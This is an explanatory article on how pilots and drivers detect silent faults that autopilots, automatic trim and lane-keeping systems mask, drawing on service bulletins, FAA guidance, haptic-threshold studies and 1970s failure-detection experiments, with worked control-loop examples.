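# How operators detect silent faults in automated control systems through the feel of the controls

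## What is control feel, and what makes a fault silent?

Control feel is the force, position and movement that an operator senses through a stick, wheel, pedal or lever. It depends on proprioception, the sense of the position, movement and effort of one's own limbs. Pilots and drivers use control feel alongside their instruments and the view outside, and occasionally it is their only sign of a fault. When an autopilot or lane-keeping system keeps the vehicle on course by holding a control against a fault, the operator no longer feels the effort of holding it.

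A car with misaligned wheels is an everyday example. If the toe is wrong (the angle at which the tyres point inwards or outwards, seen from above), the car goes straight only with the steering wheel slightly off centre. If the tilt of the wheels or of the steering axis differs between left and right, the car pulls to one side and the driver has to keep pushing back. According to Genesis' *Wheel Alignment Requirements and Best Practices* (2020), a bulletin for dealers, toe errors move the resting position of the steering wheel but do not make the car pull. A driver may therefore get a position cue without a force cue, or the reverse. Drivers can also confuse the two. According to *Steering Wheel Off Center* (2025), a service note from Stellantis, the carmaker that owns Jeep and Chrysler, some customers report a pull in a car that tracks straight because they keep trying to centre the wheel.

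*OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset paper on cars already on the market, explains that some lane-keeping systems control the steering angle, some the steering torque (the turning force) and some both. In each case a motor holds the wheel against the pull, so the driver no longer feels the force. In a car with an ordinary steering column, the driver can still see that the wheel is off centre. Genesis and Stellantis both tell technicians to switch the assistance off before they test-drive a car for a pull. Stellantis gives this instruction because the system's own lane centring can feel like a pull, not because it can hide a real one.

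The drift is small. In the Genesis test, a car travelling at 40 mph fails if it drifts about a metre sideways within six seconds, or roughly 107 metres of road.

The force can disappear even while the driver is steering. Ford's *Understanding EPAS Pull Drift Compensation (PDC)* (2016) describes an electric power steering function meant mainly for cambered roads. When the car is travelling straight above 40 km/h, the motor gradually adds steady assistance over about 45 seconds, until the driver needs little or no effort to hold the car straight. A turn can reset the assistance, and the effort returns. Ford designed the function for comfort, but a motor that cancels the pull of a sloping road will also cancel some of the pull caused by bad wheel alignment. *Assessment of the Capability of EPS to Reduce Steering Wheel Pull* (2015), an engineering paper on the same kind of feature, reports road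 tests in which the power steering corrected a severe pull.

### The control loop

All of these systems work in a loop. The target is the desired state, such as the middle of the lane or an altitude of 8,000 feet. A controller compares the target with what its sensors measure and issues a command. An actuator, usually a motor or a hydraulic cylinder, turns the command into movement of the wheels or a control surface. The output is what the vehicle then does, and the sensors feed it back to the controller. Garmin's *Autopilot, Yaw Damper, and Automatic Trim Operation* describes a light-aircraft system in which a flight director supplies the commands and the autopilot follows them through servos (small position-controlled motors) on the elevator and ailerons.

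| Signal | Example | What the operator can see | What the operator can feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Lane centre; selected altitude | A lane symbol, a mode display, the selected value | Nothing |
| Command | The torque or movement that the controller requests | Seldom anything | Nothing, unless a motor moves the control to match |
| Actuator | Steering motor; elevator servo; trim motor | The angle of the steering wheel; a turning trim wheel | Force and position, if a linkage or a motor reaches the control |
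| Output | Position in the lane; height and bank | The road, the horizon, the instruments | Acceleration and tilt, if they come on fast enough |

A fault that the controller is managing to correct is hard to detect from the output, because the controller keeps the output normal. It is easier to detect from the actuator, which has to hold an unusual position or push unusually hard to compensate for the fault.

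### Force and trim on an aeroplane

In a small aeroplane, rods and cables connect the stick to the control surfaces, so the pilot feels the force of the air on those surfaces. The controls feel soft and sluggish at low airspeed and firmer as speed rises, according to *Flight Controls*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The pilot can therefore roughly judge airspeed by feel.

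According to the same chapter, an aeroplane will fly hands-off only in a narrow combination of attitude, speed and power. Anywhere else, the pilot must hold a steady push or pull unless the trim takes over that force. Trim is the setting at which the vehicle holds its state with no force on the controls. On many light aircraft, the pilot sets it with a small wheel that moves a tab on the trailing edge of the elevator. When the tab moves up, the airflow pushes the elevator down, which lowers the nose. Many jets tilt the whole horizontal stabiliser instead. Pilots learn that if they have to keep pulling, they need nose-up trim. Plane & Pilot's *Automation In Aircraft Can Kill*, a magazine article written after a Boeing 737 Max crash, describes trim as a speed setting, because for each configuration and power the trim is right at only one airspeed.

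An aeroplane is out of trim when the pilot or autopilot has to hold a steady force on the controls. Automatic trim adjusts the trim to remove that force. Garmin's *Pitch Axis and Trim* (2026) describes a system in which the pitch servo measures the torque it is exerting and the trim runs in whichever direction reduces it. Pilots follow the same rule when they trim by hand. Once the automatic trim has finished, the steady force is gone, and the trim setting is the only remaining sign of it. Plane & Pilot suggests watching the trim wheel, which rolls nose-down by itself when power is added with the autopilot holding altitude.

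The servo in this arrangement measures torque but not its source, so a pilot who pushes on the control to feel what is happening can change what is happening. Garmin's *Overpowering Autopilot Servos* warns that even light pressure on the pitch controls with the autopilot engaged can make the trim run to an out-of-trim condition, and that prolonged pressure can drive it to its stop. The pilot then meets much larger forces than expected when the autopilot disengages. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes a worse case, in which the pilot's pressure keeps the servo from disengaging mechanically although every indication shows that the autopilot is off, and the trim keeps running against the pilot.

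### Linkages, springs and motors

All this depends on aerodynamic load reaching the pilot's hand. Gibson and Hess (1997), in *Stick and Feel System Design*, a report for NATO's aerospace research group, describe how powered controls reduced and then eliminated that load. As aircraft grew larger and faster in the 1940s, pilots could no longer move the control surfaces unaided. Power-boosted controls still passed part of the load to the stick, so it stiffened with speed. Fully powered controls passed none, so designers had to create the feel artificially. The simplest device is a spring, whose force depends only on how far the stick has moved. More elaborate devices also stiffen the stick as airspeed or the pressure of the oncoming air increases. Gibson and Hess quote an earlier engineer, Dickinson, who saw this as an opportunity for "making control forces do what we desire them to do".

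Designers choose what information artificial feel gives the pilot, so the feel usually won't reflect a fault that nobody thought of. A stick on a plain spring, for example, feels the same whether the wings are clean or iced.

In an aeroplane with mechanical linkages, the autopilot's actuators move the column, wheel and pedals along with the linkage, so a pilot with a hand on the wheel can follow what the autopilot is doing. In a fly-by-wire aeroplane, electrical signals replace the linkage, and the controls stay still under autopilot unless a motor moves them. *System for Backdrive of Flight Deck Controls During Autopilot Operation* (Cartmell, Borgens and colleagues, 1998), a Boeing patent, describes such a motor. The flight computer calculates where each control would be if a pilot were flying the same manoeuvre, an actuator drives the control there, and a sensor confirms its position. If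 the pilot moves the control far enough from that position for long enough, the autopilot disengages. Controls moved this way are called back-driven. Back-driving also prevents a jolt when the pilot takes over, because the column already matches the position of the control surfaces.

Cartmell and colleagues write that pilots generally find stationary controls unacceptable, but they are making Boeing's case for its own invention, and other manufacturers have sold many airliners with sticks that stay still. But the complaint did not come only from Boeing. *The Future Flight Deck*, by the Honourable Company of Air Pilots, reviews a 1995 paper on automated airliners and lists throttles and sticks that do not move with the autopilot among the things that limit a crew's awareness.

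### Kinds of fault

Faults differ in how they show themselves, and it helps to sort them that way, whatever component has failed.

A constant offset is a fixed error added to a sensor reading, a command or an actuator position, such as the error from a lane-keeping camera mounted slightly askew. In *Impact of lane keeping assist system camera misalignment on driver behavior* (2021), 16 people drove with a lane-keeping system that had lateral errors of up to 0.66 metres. The largest error moved the car's average position by only 0.1 metres, though by 0.2 metres for some drivers, and steering reversals became more frequent as the error grew. The drivers may have been steering against the system much of the time, whether or not they could have reported it.

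A slow drift is an offset that grows. The torque sensor in a truck's power steering can gradually lose its calibration. In the typical case described in Fleet Maintenance's *Diagnosing torque sensor drift in electronic power steering systems*, the driver complains of a slight pull, and the complaint persists even though the alignment and tyres check out. The FAA's policy statement *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation* (2001) describes an airliner that rolled into a steep bank while cruising at about 31,000 feet, an incident that US accident investigators took up in 1991. The crew found out when failure lights for the inertial navigation system prompted them to cross-check their instruments, and they lost nearly 10,000 feet before they recovered. The investigation found that an autopilot failure could roll the aeroplane so slowly that the crew might barely perceive it.

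In a passive failure, the automation stops acting without a jerk. The vehicle carries on as before until the road bends or a gust hits, and an operator with a hand on the control may feel only that the usual resistance is gone.

In a runaway, by contrast, an actuator keeps moving when it should have stopped. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety notice *Autopilots and Trim Runaways in General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) lists the signs as unexpected pitch changes, heavy control forces, a trim motor that starts without a command and a trim wheel that keeps turning. Runaways are easy to feel but leave little time to respond. Plane & Pilot puts the threshold for dealing with a roll hardover, a runaway of the aileron servo, at three seconds, by which time the aeroplane may already have banked nearly 60 degrees.

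Finally, the vehicle's response to its controls can change, so that the same stick movement produces less roll or produces it later. Ice has this effect on an aeroplane. This kind of change is the hardest to detect from a steady reading, because it appears only when someone moves the control.

### Silent faults and masking

A silent fault is one that triggers no alarm, light or message for the operator. It can still be severe or easy to feel. For example, a car that pulls hard to the left with no warning light has a silent fault, even though the driver can easily feel it. Whether a fault is silent depends as much on what the designers chose to monitor as on what broke.

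A display can also be on but show the wrong status. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) compared the lane-detection status that production cars showed their drivers with the confidence of a separate vision system watching the same road. When the driver was not in control and the display read "detected" but the other system's confidence was low, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the two agreed. The second system's camera was not the car's own, so some of the disagreements may be that system's mistakes, but the extra variation in lane position suggests that many were not.

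Masking is compensation for a fault that keeps the vehicle behaving normally and so removes signs of the fault. The FAA's policy statement gives the clearest example, in which ice builds up on an aeroplane flying slowly on autopilot. A pilot flying by hand would have a better chance of noticing the controls change. The autopilot keeps adding correction until it has used up its control authority, the range of movement or force that it can command. Nobody is watching the margin, meaning the authority still left, as it shrinks. When it runs out, the autopilot disengages, and the crew, who may have felt nothing, suddenly have an aeroplane that is out of trim, close to the stall and handling badly.

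An autopilot can hold an aeroplane out of trim, and US federal regulations (eCFR) account for this. The test conditions in a rule on out-of-trim handling include the largest mistrim that the autopilot can sustain in level flight at high-speed cruise.

When approving autopilots, the FAA had long assumed that crews would notice trouble through their training and procedures, a dedicated failure warning, or the way the aeroplane looked, sounded and moved. By 2001 it had concluded that the aeroplane's look, sound and movement were not enough, and it asked for an alert before the autopilot reached its limits. One commenter objected that crews would rely on the alert and monitor less, and others expected frequent nuisance alarms. The FAA agreed that the alert thresholds had to be set carefully, but rejected the argument about reliance. Human-factors guidance from the US Department of Transportation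 (2013) still calls for an alert when the aeroplane is significantly out of trim under autopilot.

### Noticing, identifying, correcting

"Detecting" a fault can mean noticing that something is wrong, identifying what it is, or correcting for it. An operator who is good at one of these may not be good at the others.

The truck driver with the drifting torque sensor notices a problem immediately, but a technician with proper equipment cannot identify the cause. Stellantis's service note explains how to get from noticing a fault to identifying it. If the car leads to one side with the wheel held straight, the suspected causes are a left-right difference in wheel or steering-axis tilt, or a tyre worn into a cone. If the wheel sits off centre and the car runs straight, the suspected cause is the toe. If the wheel is off centre and the car leads the same way, the remedy is to correct the alignment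 and then check the calibration of the steering-angle sensor. These checks take a quiet road and some patience. Most drivers just hold the wheel a little to one side to compensate, and after a week they may no longer notice that they do it.

In an emergency, pilots have to correct a problem before identifying its cause. The Civil Aviation Authority tells pilots with a trim runaway to disconnect the autopilot and trim system, retrim by hand and stabilise the flight path before troubleshooting. Control feel suits that order fairly well. A pilot who has to keep pulling knows which way to trim, but can't tell from the pull alone whether a load has shifted or a trim motor has run too far.

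## How does a controller hide a fault, and what can the hand still feel?

A short calculation shows where a fault goes when a controller corrects for it.

Suppose a vehicle follows the equation

dy/dt = −a·y + b·(u + d)

The output y might be an aeroplane's bank angle in degrees, with a target of 0. The actuator adds an offset d to the controller's command u, so the control surface gets u + d. The term −a·y represents the aeroplane's tendency to roll level by itself, and b is the strength of the actuator. Let a = b = 1 and d = 2, with time in seconds. These values make the arithmetic easy and don't describe any real aircraft.

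With no controller, u stays at 0. The aeroplane banks to 2 degrees, where its tendency to level itself balances the offset. The instrument shows the full 2 degrees, so anyone who can read it can see the fault.

### From the output to the command

A proportional controller sets its command in proportion to the error. With a gain of 4, the command is −4y, and the bank settles at 0.4 degrees with a command of −1.6. Four-fifths of the fault now appears in the command instead of the output. A higher gain shifts more of the fault into the command. At a gain of 19, the bank is 0.1 degrees and the command is −1.9. Proportional control can't remove the error completely, because with no error there would be no command to oppose the offset.

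Integral action removes the rest of the error. The controller sums the error over time and adds a correction proportional to that sum, so the correction keeps changing as long as any error remains. It stops changing only when y is exactly 0, and by then the command is −2 and the bank angle is back to what it was before the fault.

If the integral gain is also 4 and the fault occurs suddenly in level flight, the bank peaks at about 0.3 degrees after half a second. Five seconds later it is back within a hundredth of a degree of level. An operator who was looking elsewhere will see nothing wrong on the instrument afterwards.

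A fault that grows slowly doesn't even cause the bump. If the offset increases by 0.1 every second, the bank settles at 0.025 degrees and is still there after 20 seconds, when the offset has reached 2 and the command is nearly −2.

The controller's command is therefore a fairly good measure of the fault, if anybody looks at it. But a lopsided fuel load would also need a steady command, and the pilot can't tell an actuator fault from a sensor fault by the command alone. Suppose the actuator is sound and the bank sensor reads 2 degrees too high. The controller brings the reading to 0, so the true bank is −2, and it holds the aeroplane there with a command of −2. The reading and the command are the same as with the faulty actuator, so the pilot has to check the horizon or a second instrument to tell which fault it is.

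### Loss of margin

Suppose the command is limited to 3 units in either direction. With the fault, the controller is already using 2 units on one side, so the margin there is 1, while the margin on the other side has grown from 3 to 5. The bank angle doesn't show that the margins have changed.

Then a disturbance of 1.5 pushes the same way as the fault. A healthy aeroplane would need a command of −1.5, half its control authority. The faulty one needs −3.5, but the controller saturates at its limit of −3, and the bank settles at 0.5 degrees. Because the operator sees this small error appear with the disturbance, they will probably blame the disturbance, although it accounts for less than half of the load.

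The error stops at 0.5 only because this aeroplane levels itself. A car that has drifted sideways does not return to the middle of its lane by itself, so a = 0 and the same shortfall would make y grow by 0.5 every second.

Saturation also disrupts the recovery. While the error lasts, the integral total keeps growing even though the actuator is already at its limit. When the disturbance stops, the command stays at −3 until the total has run down, and the aeroplane rolls towards a bank of −1. Engineers call this windup, and most controllers include something to prevent it.

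### When the controller disconnects

If the controller disconnects and its command drops to 0, the offset acts alone. The bank starts to change at 2 degrees a second, reaches 1.3 degrees after one second and settles at 2 degrees. The aeroplane responds as it would have at the start with no controller, except that the pilot now gets the whole fault at once, at a time they may not have chosen.

A disconnection during the disturbance is worse. The bank angle goes from 0.5 towards 3.5 degrees, starting at 3 degrees a second. Holding the aeroplane level would take a command of −3.5, which the actuator can't deliver, so the pilot can only hold the control at its limit and accept the remaining half a degree of bank.

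Some systems keep their last correction when they disconnect instead of dropping it, so the bank stays at 0 and the fault stays hidden. If the fault later clears, for example because a sticking actuator frees itself, the leftover correction of −2 has nothing to cancel and rolls the aeroplane in the opposite direction to the fault.

### Where the offset appears in four arrangements

Some part of the control system has to hold the correction of −2, and the design of the controls determines whether the pilot can feel it. Suppose the stick needs 5 newtons of force for each unit of command. Holding −2 by hand then takes 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water.

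| Arrangement | Where the −2 sits | What a hand on the control feels | What happens on disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person steering directly | In the person's arm | A displaced stick and a steady 10 newtons | There is nothing to disconnect |
| Autopilot with back-driven controls | In the autopilot's servo, with the stick moved to match | A displaced stick, with the motor carrying the force | The stick is in the right place, but the pilot must take up 10 newtons at once |
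| Autopilot with automatic trim | In the trim | No steady force | The bank stays near 0 |
| Compensating layer between stick and actuator | Inside the layer | A centred stick and no force | If the layer drops its correction, the bank heads for 2 with the stick centred |

A person steering directly is the controller and feels their own control input through proprioception. They can trim the force away, but they have to do so deliberately, and winding the trim a long way to one side at least gives them a chance to wonder why it was needed.

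Pilots can easily miss the position cue from back-driven controls. A stick that has crept slightly left over ten minutes looks much like one that hasn't moved, unless the pilot remembers where it was. If the stick stays still under autopilot, the pilot loses the position cue too.

Automatic trim removes the steady load on the servo, as integral action removes the steady error in bank angle, by moving the whole −2 from the servo to the trim. Whether the control column then stays displaced depends on the hardware. A trim tab holds the elevator at an angle, so a column linked to the elevator stays displaced too. A tilting stabiliser replaces the elevator's deflection, so the column can return to about neutral. If the trim can only reach −1.5, the servo holds the remaining −0.5, and after a disconnection the bank drifts to 0.5 unless the pilot holds that part by hand.

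In the fourth arrangement, the person is steering but still can't feel the fault, because the layer adds −2 to the stick's command. The aeroplane flies level with the stick centred, so the pilot has good reason to think nothing is wrong. Many adaptive and learned controllers do something similar, as does Ford's power steering function, which gradually takes over the effort of holding a car straight.

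In this arrangement the pilot can feel the loss of margin, but only through large movements. Full stick to one side commands −3, the layer changes this to −5, and the actuator stops at −3. The offset then adds 2, so the aeroplane settles at a bank of −1. Full stick to the other side takes it to 3. On the weak side, the last two-thirds of the stick's travel does nothing, although the spring feels the same in both directions.

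### How small a change can a hand feel?

A force that reaches the hand must still be large enough to notice. Touch researchers measure this threshold as the just noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can reliably detect, and usually give it as a percentage of the starting value. If the percentage is the same for light and heavy loads, the threshold follows Weber's law.

*Evaluation of Direct Haptic 4D Volume Rendering of Partially Segmented Data* (2017), a paper on a simulator for liver punctures, cites earlier measurements in which the smallest detectable change in force on the hand and arm was 15% at 6 newtons and 26% at half a newton. That is about 0.9 newtons for the heavier load and 0.13 newtons for the lighter one, so the smallest detectable change is much smaller for light forces, even though it is a larger percentage of the force.

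Researchers at TU Delft have measured the smallest differences people can feel in an aircraft side-stick, to learn how faithfully a flight simulator has to reproduce the feel of a real stick. In *On the relationship between the force JND and the stiffness JND*, Fu, Van Paassen and Mulder (2017) had eight people move a stick left and right in pairs of five-second runs and say in which run it was stiffer. The difference in stiffness shrank after two correct answers in a row and grew after a wrong one, until it hovered at a level where people were right about 80% of the time. This threshold averaged 12% and was about the same for a soft, a medium and a stiff stick.

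Participants said afterwards that they had judged stiffness by pushing the stick to the same angle in both runs and comparing the force at the end of the push. But they had unknowingly moved the stiffer stick about 3% less far. A stick that is 12% stiffer but moves 3% less far pushes back only 8 or 9% harder, so Fu and colleagues put the threshold for force at about 8%. In a second experiment, a screen showed people how far to push, which removed the error in position and lowered the threshold for stiffness to the threshold for force.

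This helps explain why the earlier estimates of the stiffness threshold that Fu and colleagues list range from 8% to 23%. The 8% comes from an experiment in which people always moved the same distance. When the distance varied, which is closer to what a pilot experiences in turbulence, the same researchers found 22%.

If the 8% figure is right, a pilot already holding 20 newtons would notice a change of about 1.6 newtons or more, which is an offset of 0.3 on the stick in the worked example. A pilot with a well-trimmed stick, who feels almost no force, should notice a much smaller change. Careful trimming by hand therefore also makes the next fault easier to feel.

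Real sticks have more than a spring in them. They also have inertia, which resists changes of speed, and damping, which resists speed itself. Fu, Landman and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Human Difference Threshold in Perceiving Mechanical Properties from Force*, studied how these properties affect one another's thresholds, and Fu, van Paassen and Mulder (2020), in *Human Threshold Model for Perceiving Changes in System Dynamics*, combined the results into one rule. For a stick with stiffness k, mass m and damping b, moved back and forth at frequency ω, the total resistance has the size

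|H| = √[(k − m·ω²)² + (b·ω)²]

The bracketed term with k and m is the part of the resistance that depends on how far the stick has moved, and b·ω is the part that depends on how fast it is moving. In experiments where people moved the stick in a steady rhythm, about once a second, the smallest change they could feel in either part was the same fraction of |H|.

If the spring part is 3 and the damping part is 4, the total is 5, not 7. Assuming a round threshold of 10% of the total, the spring part has to change by 0.5, or 17% of its own value, before anyone notices. Without the damping, a 10% change would be enough. A designer who adds damping to make a stick feel smooth therefore also makes changes in its stiffness harder to feel.

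All these results are best cases for detecting a silent fault. The Delft participants compared two runs back to back, knew that one was stiffer and had nothing else to do. No stick changed slowly while they held it. A pilot facing a slow fault has only a memory of how the controls felt earlier, and we can learn little from the percentages about how good that memory is. The more useful evidence on slow changes comes from people watching displays.

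### Gai and Curry's model of noticing

In the 1970s Eliezer Gai, a doctoral student at MIT, and Renwick Curry, who chaired his thesis committee, modeled how a person might notice an offset in a jittery instrument reading. *A Model of the Human Observer in Failure Detection Tasks* (Gai and Curry, 1976) presents the general model, and *Failure Detection by Pilots During Automatic Landing* (Gai and Curry, 1977) applies it to pilots. Gai's thesis, *Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty* (1975), contains the derivation and the data.

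The model assumes that the observer knows roughly how the instrument behaves without a fault and predicts each new reading from the earlier ones. It represents this process as a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings. The filter corrects its estimate a little after each new reading and gives less weight to noisier ones. The difference between the actual and predicted readings is called the residual.

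While the instrument is working properly, the residuals scatter around zero. An offset in the instrument shifts their average but doesn't change the scatter. To notice the fault, a person therefore has to notice that the average has moved, which is seldom possible from a single reading. Gai first tried to explain each detection by the size of the residual when the person pressed the button. That size was not unusual, so he concluded that people were adding up evidence over time.

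In the model the sum S changes with every look at the instrument:

new S = old S + r − θ/2, or 0 if that is negative

Here r is the residual, measured in units of its normal scatter, and θ is the size of shift the observer is looking for. Subtracting half of θ makes the sum drift down on average under ordinary scatter and up under a large enough fault. The sum resets to zero because the observer doesn't have to report that all is well. Without the reset, a long healthy period would build up a large negative sum, which would delay detection of a new fault. A second sum does the same for shifts in the other direction.

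The observer reports a fault when the sum passes a threshold, which depends on how many false alarms and misses the observer will accept. Gai took the basic rule from the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential analysis, a method for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. With a 5% risk of each kind of error, the evidence must favour a fault by 19 to 1. The reset makes false alarms more frequent, so the model uses a somewhat higher threshold.

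If θ is 0.25 and the threshold is 12, again for illustration, a fault that moves the average residual by 1 raises the sum by 0.875 at each look and takes about 14 looks to notice. A fault half as large takes 32. A fault that moves the average by only 0.1 adds less than the model subtracts, so the sum keeps falling back to zero and crosses the threshold only after a chance run of high readings.

An observer with several instruments has to divide attention among them, and the model treats an instrument as noisier the less attention it gets. If a pilot spends 40% of the time on the glideslope needle (which shows whether the aeroplane is above or below its approach path) and 10% on the airspeed indicator, the model multiplies the observation noise by 2.5 for the needle and by 10 for the airspeed indicator.

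### What the experiments found

Gai first tested the model on a bar that wandered up and down a screen. At some point its average position shifted, and two graduate students pressed a button when they noticed. They took 21 and 17 seconds on average to notice the smallest sudden shift, and 4 and 3 seconds to notice the largest. The size of the shift multiplied by the time was roughly constant for each student, as it should be if people add up evidence until they have enough.

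When every trial ended after ten seconds, the same students noticed the smallest shift in under five seconds. They knew that a shift had to come before the end, and the model fitted best when the risk of a false alarm they accepted rose as time ran out. So part of the delay in noticing a fault comes from the observer's caution, and an operator who expects a fault within seconds will be much less cautious than one who has not seen a fault for a year.

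In another session the bar drifted away steadily. Participants took about 5 seconds on average to notice the fastest drift and 12 or 13 to notice the slowest, which again fit the model of an observer who adds up evidence. In that model, a drift a quarter as fast takes twice as long to notice and is half as large when noticed. Slowness alone doesn't hide a fault from such an observer, because the observer always compares the reading with a fixed idea of normal.

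People don't always keep that fixed idea. In another experiment, Gai showed people a faint signal that grew stronger with each look and asked for a decision after each one. They tended to repeat their previous answer even when it was wrong, and the first answer influenced the later ones although the signal was weakest then. Someone who decides early that a slowly growing fault is nothing may still think so once it is plain enough to see.

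The landing experiment used a Boeing 707 cockpit simulator that did not move. Each run covered the last five minutes of a fully automatic approach, and the participant in the pilot's seat could only watch. In 90% of the runs, either the airspeed indicator or the glideslope indicator developed an offset of one of four sizes. The participant pressed a button when they noticed the fault, then wrote down which instrument had failed. One of the two participants had flown Air Force jet trainers, and the other had no practical flying experience but knew the simulator well.

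In the first set of runs the offset appeared almost at once. In the second it built up gradually, covering about two-thirds of its final size in 20 seconds. The average times to notice, in seconds, were as follows, with the participants under the initials that Gai used:

| Fault | B.M., smallest offset | B.M., largest offset | C.C., smallest offset | C.C., largest offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed, sudden | 20.8 | 6.3 | 25.4 | 8.2 |
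| Glideslope, sudden | 16.4 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 5.0 |
| Airspeed, gradual | 62.4 | 20.2 | no time given | 28.4 |
| Glideslope, gradual | 14.2 | 4.9 | 28.5 | 5.9 |

Larger offsets took less time to notice. In the first set, glideslope offsets also took less time than airspeed offsets, which fits the idea that pilots look at the glideslope more. Gradual airspeed faults took about three times as long to notice as sudden ones. Gai attributed the longer times in the second set mainly to the slower onset. But he had also slowed the simulated disturbances and halved the size of the glideslope faults between the two sets. B.M. noticed these smaller, slower glideslope faults slightly sooner than the earlier ones. We therefore can't tell from the data how much of the change in either row came from the slow onset.

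Gai judged that the model predicted the times well, but he had chosen some of its settings by trial and error and changed θ for the second set to get a good fit. The evidence is also thinner than later accounts suggest. *Lessons Lost*, a review of research on failure detection, describes the 1977 version as a test of two pilots, but if it is the same experiment, only one of the two subjects was a pilot.

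A bigger difficulty for masked faults is that the simulated offsets affected only the instruments, not the signals the autopilot used, so the autopilot did not respond to them. Each wrong reading stayed on the panel until somebody noticed it, and the evidence kept growing for as long as the person watched.

In the worked example, the bank angle departs from 0 for a few seconds after the sudden fault and then returns. An observer who adds up the error in the bank will never reach a total of more than 0.5, however long the fault lasts. In Gai and Curry's model, the sum would even fall back to zero. If the observer's threshold is higher than this sum ever gets, they in practice can't detect the fault from the output. An observer who watched the command instead would add another 2 units to their total every second. Error starts to build up in the output again only once the controller has saturated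 and has no margin left.

Gai recommended repeating the landing experiment with faults in the aeroplane and its controls as well as in the instruments, and with only a few faults spread over many days. He also wanted to extend the model to people who steer while watching for faults, because he suspected that steering would change how well they detect them.

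## Do people who steer notice faults sooner than people who watch?

By the late 1970s, researchers had reached opposite answers to Gai's question about steering. Psychologists at the University of Illinois found that people noticed a change in a simulated vehicle sooner when they were steering it. Researchers at MIT found that pilots noticed faults sooner in whatever the autopilot was controlling. The Illinois group attributed its result to proprioception, so the disagreement affects how much we should expect operators to learn from the feel of the controls.

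There are good reasons to expect either result. *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977) starts from the same idea as Gai and Curry, that an observer compares what a system is doing with an internal model of what it normally does. People who steer know what control inputs they have made, so they can predict the vehicle's response more exactly than someone who only watches. If a change in the vehicle makes them steer differently, they may also feel the difference in their hand.

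But a person who steers can also mask a fault, as an autopilot does. Someone who adapts fully to the fault brings the error on the display back to normal, leaving only their hand movements unusual. Wickens and Kessel cite experiments in which people were less sensitive to proprioception than to vision, especially when the two conflicted. They also cite an engineer, McDonnell, who had seen people adapt successfully to a change without noticing it. Steering also takes up attention that someone who only watches can use to look for faults.

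### The Illinois tracking task

In the 1977 experiment, also published as a journal article in 1979, five student pilots used a spring-centred stick to make a cursor follow a moving target on a small screen. Random disturbances pushed the cursor about, as gusts push an aeroplane. In the monitoring mode, an autopilot steered and the student only watched. Wickens and Kessel adjusted the autopilot's time delay for each student so that it tracked about as accurately as the student did.

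The fault was a sudden change in how the cursor responded to the stick. If u is the position of the stick, the speed of the cursor along each axis was

v = (1 − a)·u + a·∫u dt

The first term makes the cursor's speed follow the stick. The integral adds speed for as long as the student holds the stick to one side, and that speed remains when the stick returns to the centre. Normally a was 0.3, and it jumped to 0.9 at the fault.

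Suppose a student holds the stick one unit to the right for one second. The cursor is then moving at a speed of 1 with either value of a. When the student centres the stick, the normal cursor slows at once to 0.3, but the faulty one slows only to 0.9. To stop the faulty cursor on the target, the student has to start braking earlier and push back harder.

Each trial lasted 150 seconds and contained four or six faults, so each student faced 30 faults in each condition. The computer introduced a fault only when the tracking error was small, because otherwise the cursor sometimes jumped visibly. Students pressed a trigger on the stick when they noticed a fault. If they didn't press it within six seconds, the cursor went back to normal and the fault counted as missed.

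All five students responded faster when they were steering. They also missed more faults, as the averages for the group show:

| Second task | Faults noticed, steering | Faults noticed, monitoring | False alarms, steering | False alarms, monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 69% | 12% | 14% |
| Easier | 40% | 64% | 12% | 13% |
| Harder | 35% | 52% | 11% | 18% |

The second task was to use the other hand to keep an unstable cursor centred. The false-alarm figures are the share of fault-free six-second periods in which the student pressed the trigger.

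Wickens and Kessel describe detection in the manual mode as "only slightly less accurate", because their measure of accuracy also rises when false alarms are rare. That is a reasonable way to measure sensitivity, but a passenger would care more about the missed faults. The speed advantage is also less certain than it looks, because the average times cover only the faults that students noticed within six seconds. If people who were steering tended to notice a fault quickly or not at all, their average was low partly because it included few slow detections.

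### Practice at steering and practice at watching

A follow-up experiment gave a clearer result. The students in 1977 had both steered and monitored, so what they learned in one mode could have affected how they performed in the other. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens divided 18 students into three groups of six. One group steered for three days and then monitored for three, another monitored first and then steered, and the third monitored for all six days.

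This time the people who steered noticed faults both sooner and more accurately. Kessel and Wickens combined the two measures into one score, ten times the accuracy minus the response time in seconds. The gap in scores between steering and monitoring was about five times as large as in the earlier experiment. Monitors did about as well as before, and nearly all of the increase came from better detection by the people who steered. Kessel and Wickens suggest that the earlier students had learned to rely on the screen when monitoring and kept doing so when they steered, so they made less use of what they could feel.

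When the groups switched tasks, the students who had steered first became better monitors than those who had started out monitoring. Extra time in the laboratory doesn't seem to explain this, because the group that monitored for all six days did no better in the second half than in the first. Monitoring first gave people only a small lead on their first day of steering, and it was gone by the next day. *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) reported the same result in a journal. With six people in each group, the benefit of steering before monitoring was only just statistically significant.

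Proprioception can't have helped the former steerers while they were monitoring, because a monitor has no steering movements to feel. Steering must have taught them something they could later use by sight alone, presumably a better idea of how the cursor ought to respond. Something about steering itself also helped, because after the changeover both groups had experience of both modes, yet the people who were now steering still did better than the people who were now monitoring.

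### Was it the hand?

Wickens and Kessel had evidence that students who steered noticed faults sooner because of what they felt through the hand. After a fault, students began to move the stick faster as they adapted, before they pressed the trigger. They also tended to respond sooner when the stick was moving faster 0.6 seconds after the fault. This link was weak (partial correlation −0.17), and the error on the screen predicted response time better.

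The third piece of evidence was timing. In the manual mode, detections accumulated quickly until about 1 to 1.3 seconds after the fault, then slowed abruptly. In the monitoring mode they accumulated more smoothly. Wickens and Kessel attributed the early burst to feel, and thought the slower detections came from watching the error on the screen, which the student's own corrections had by then made smaller. They suggested that the burst was short because people soon forget how the normal movements felt. If they were right, feel helps a person notice a sudden change but is much less useful for a fault that has been there for a minute.

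All of this evidence is about hand movements, so it doesn't show what the student felt. A student who saw the change early would also start correcting and press the trigger early, which would produce the same correlation even if the student felt nothing unusual.

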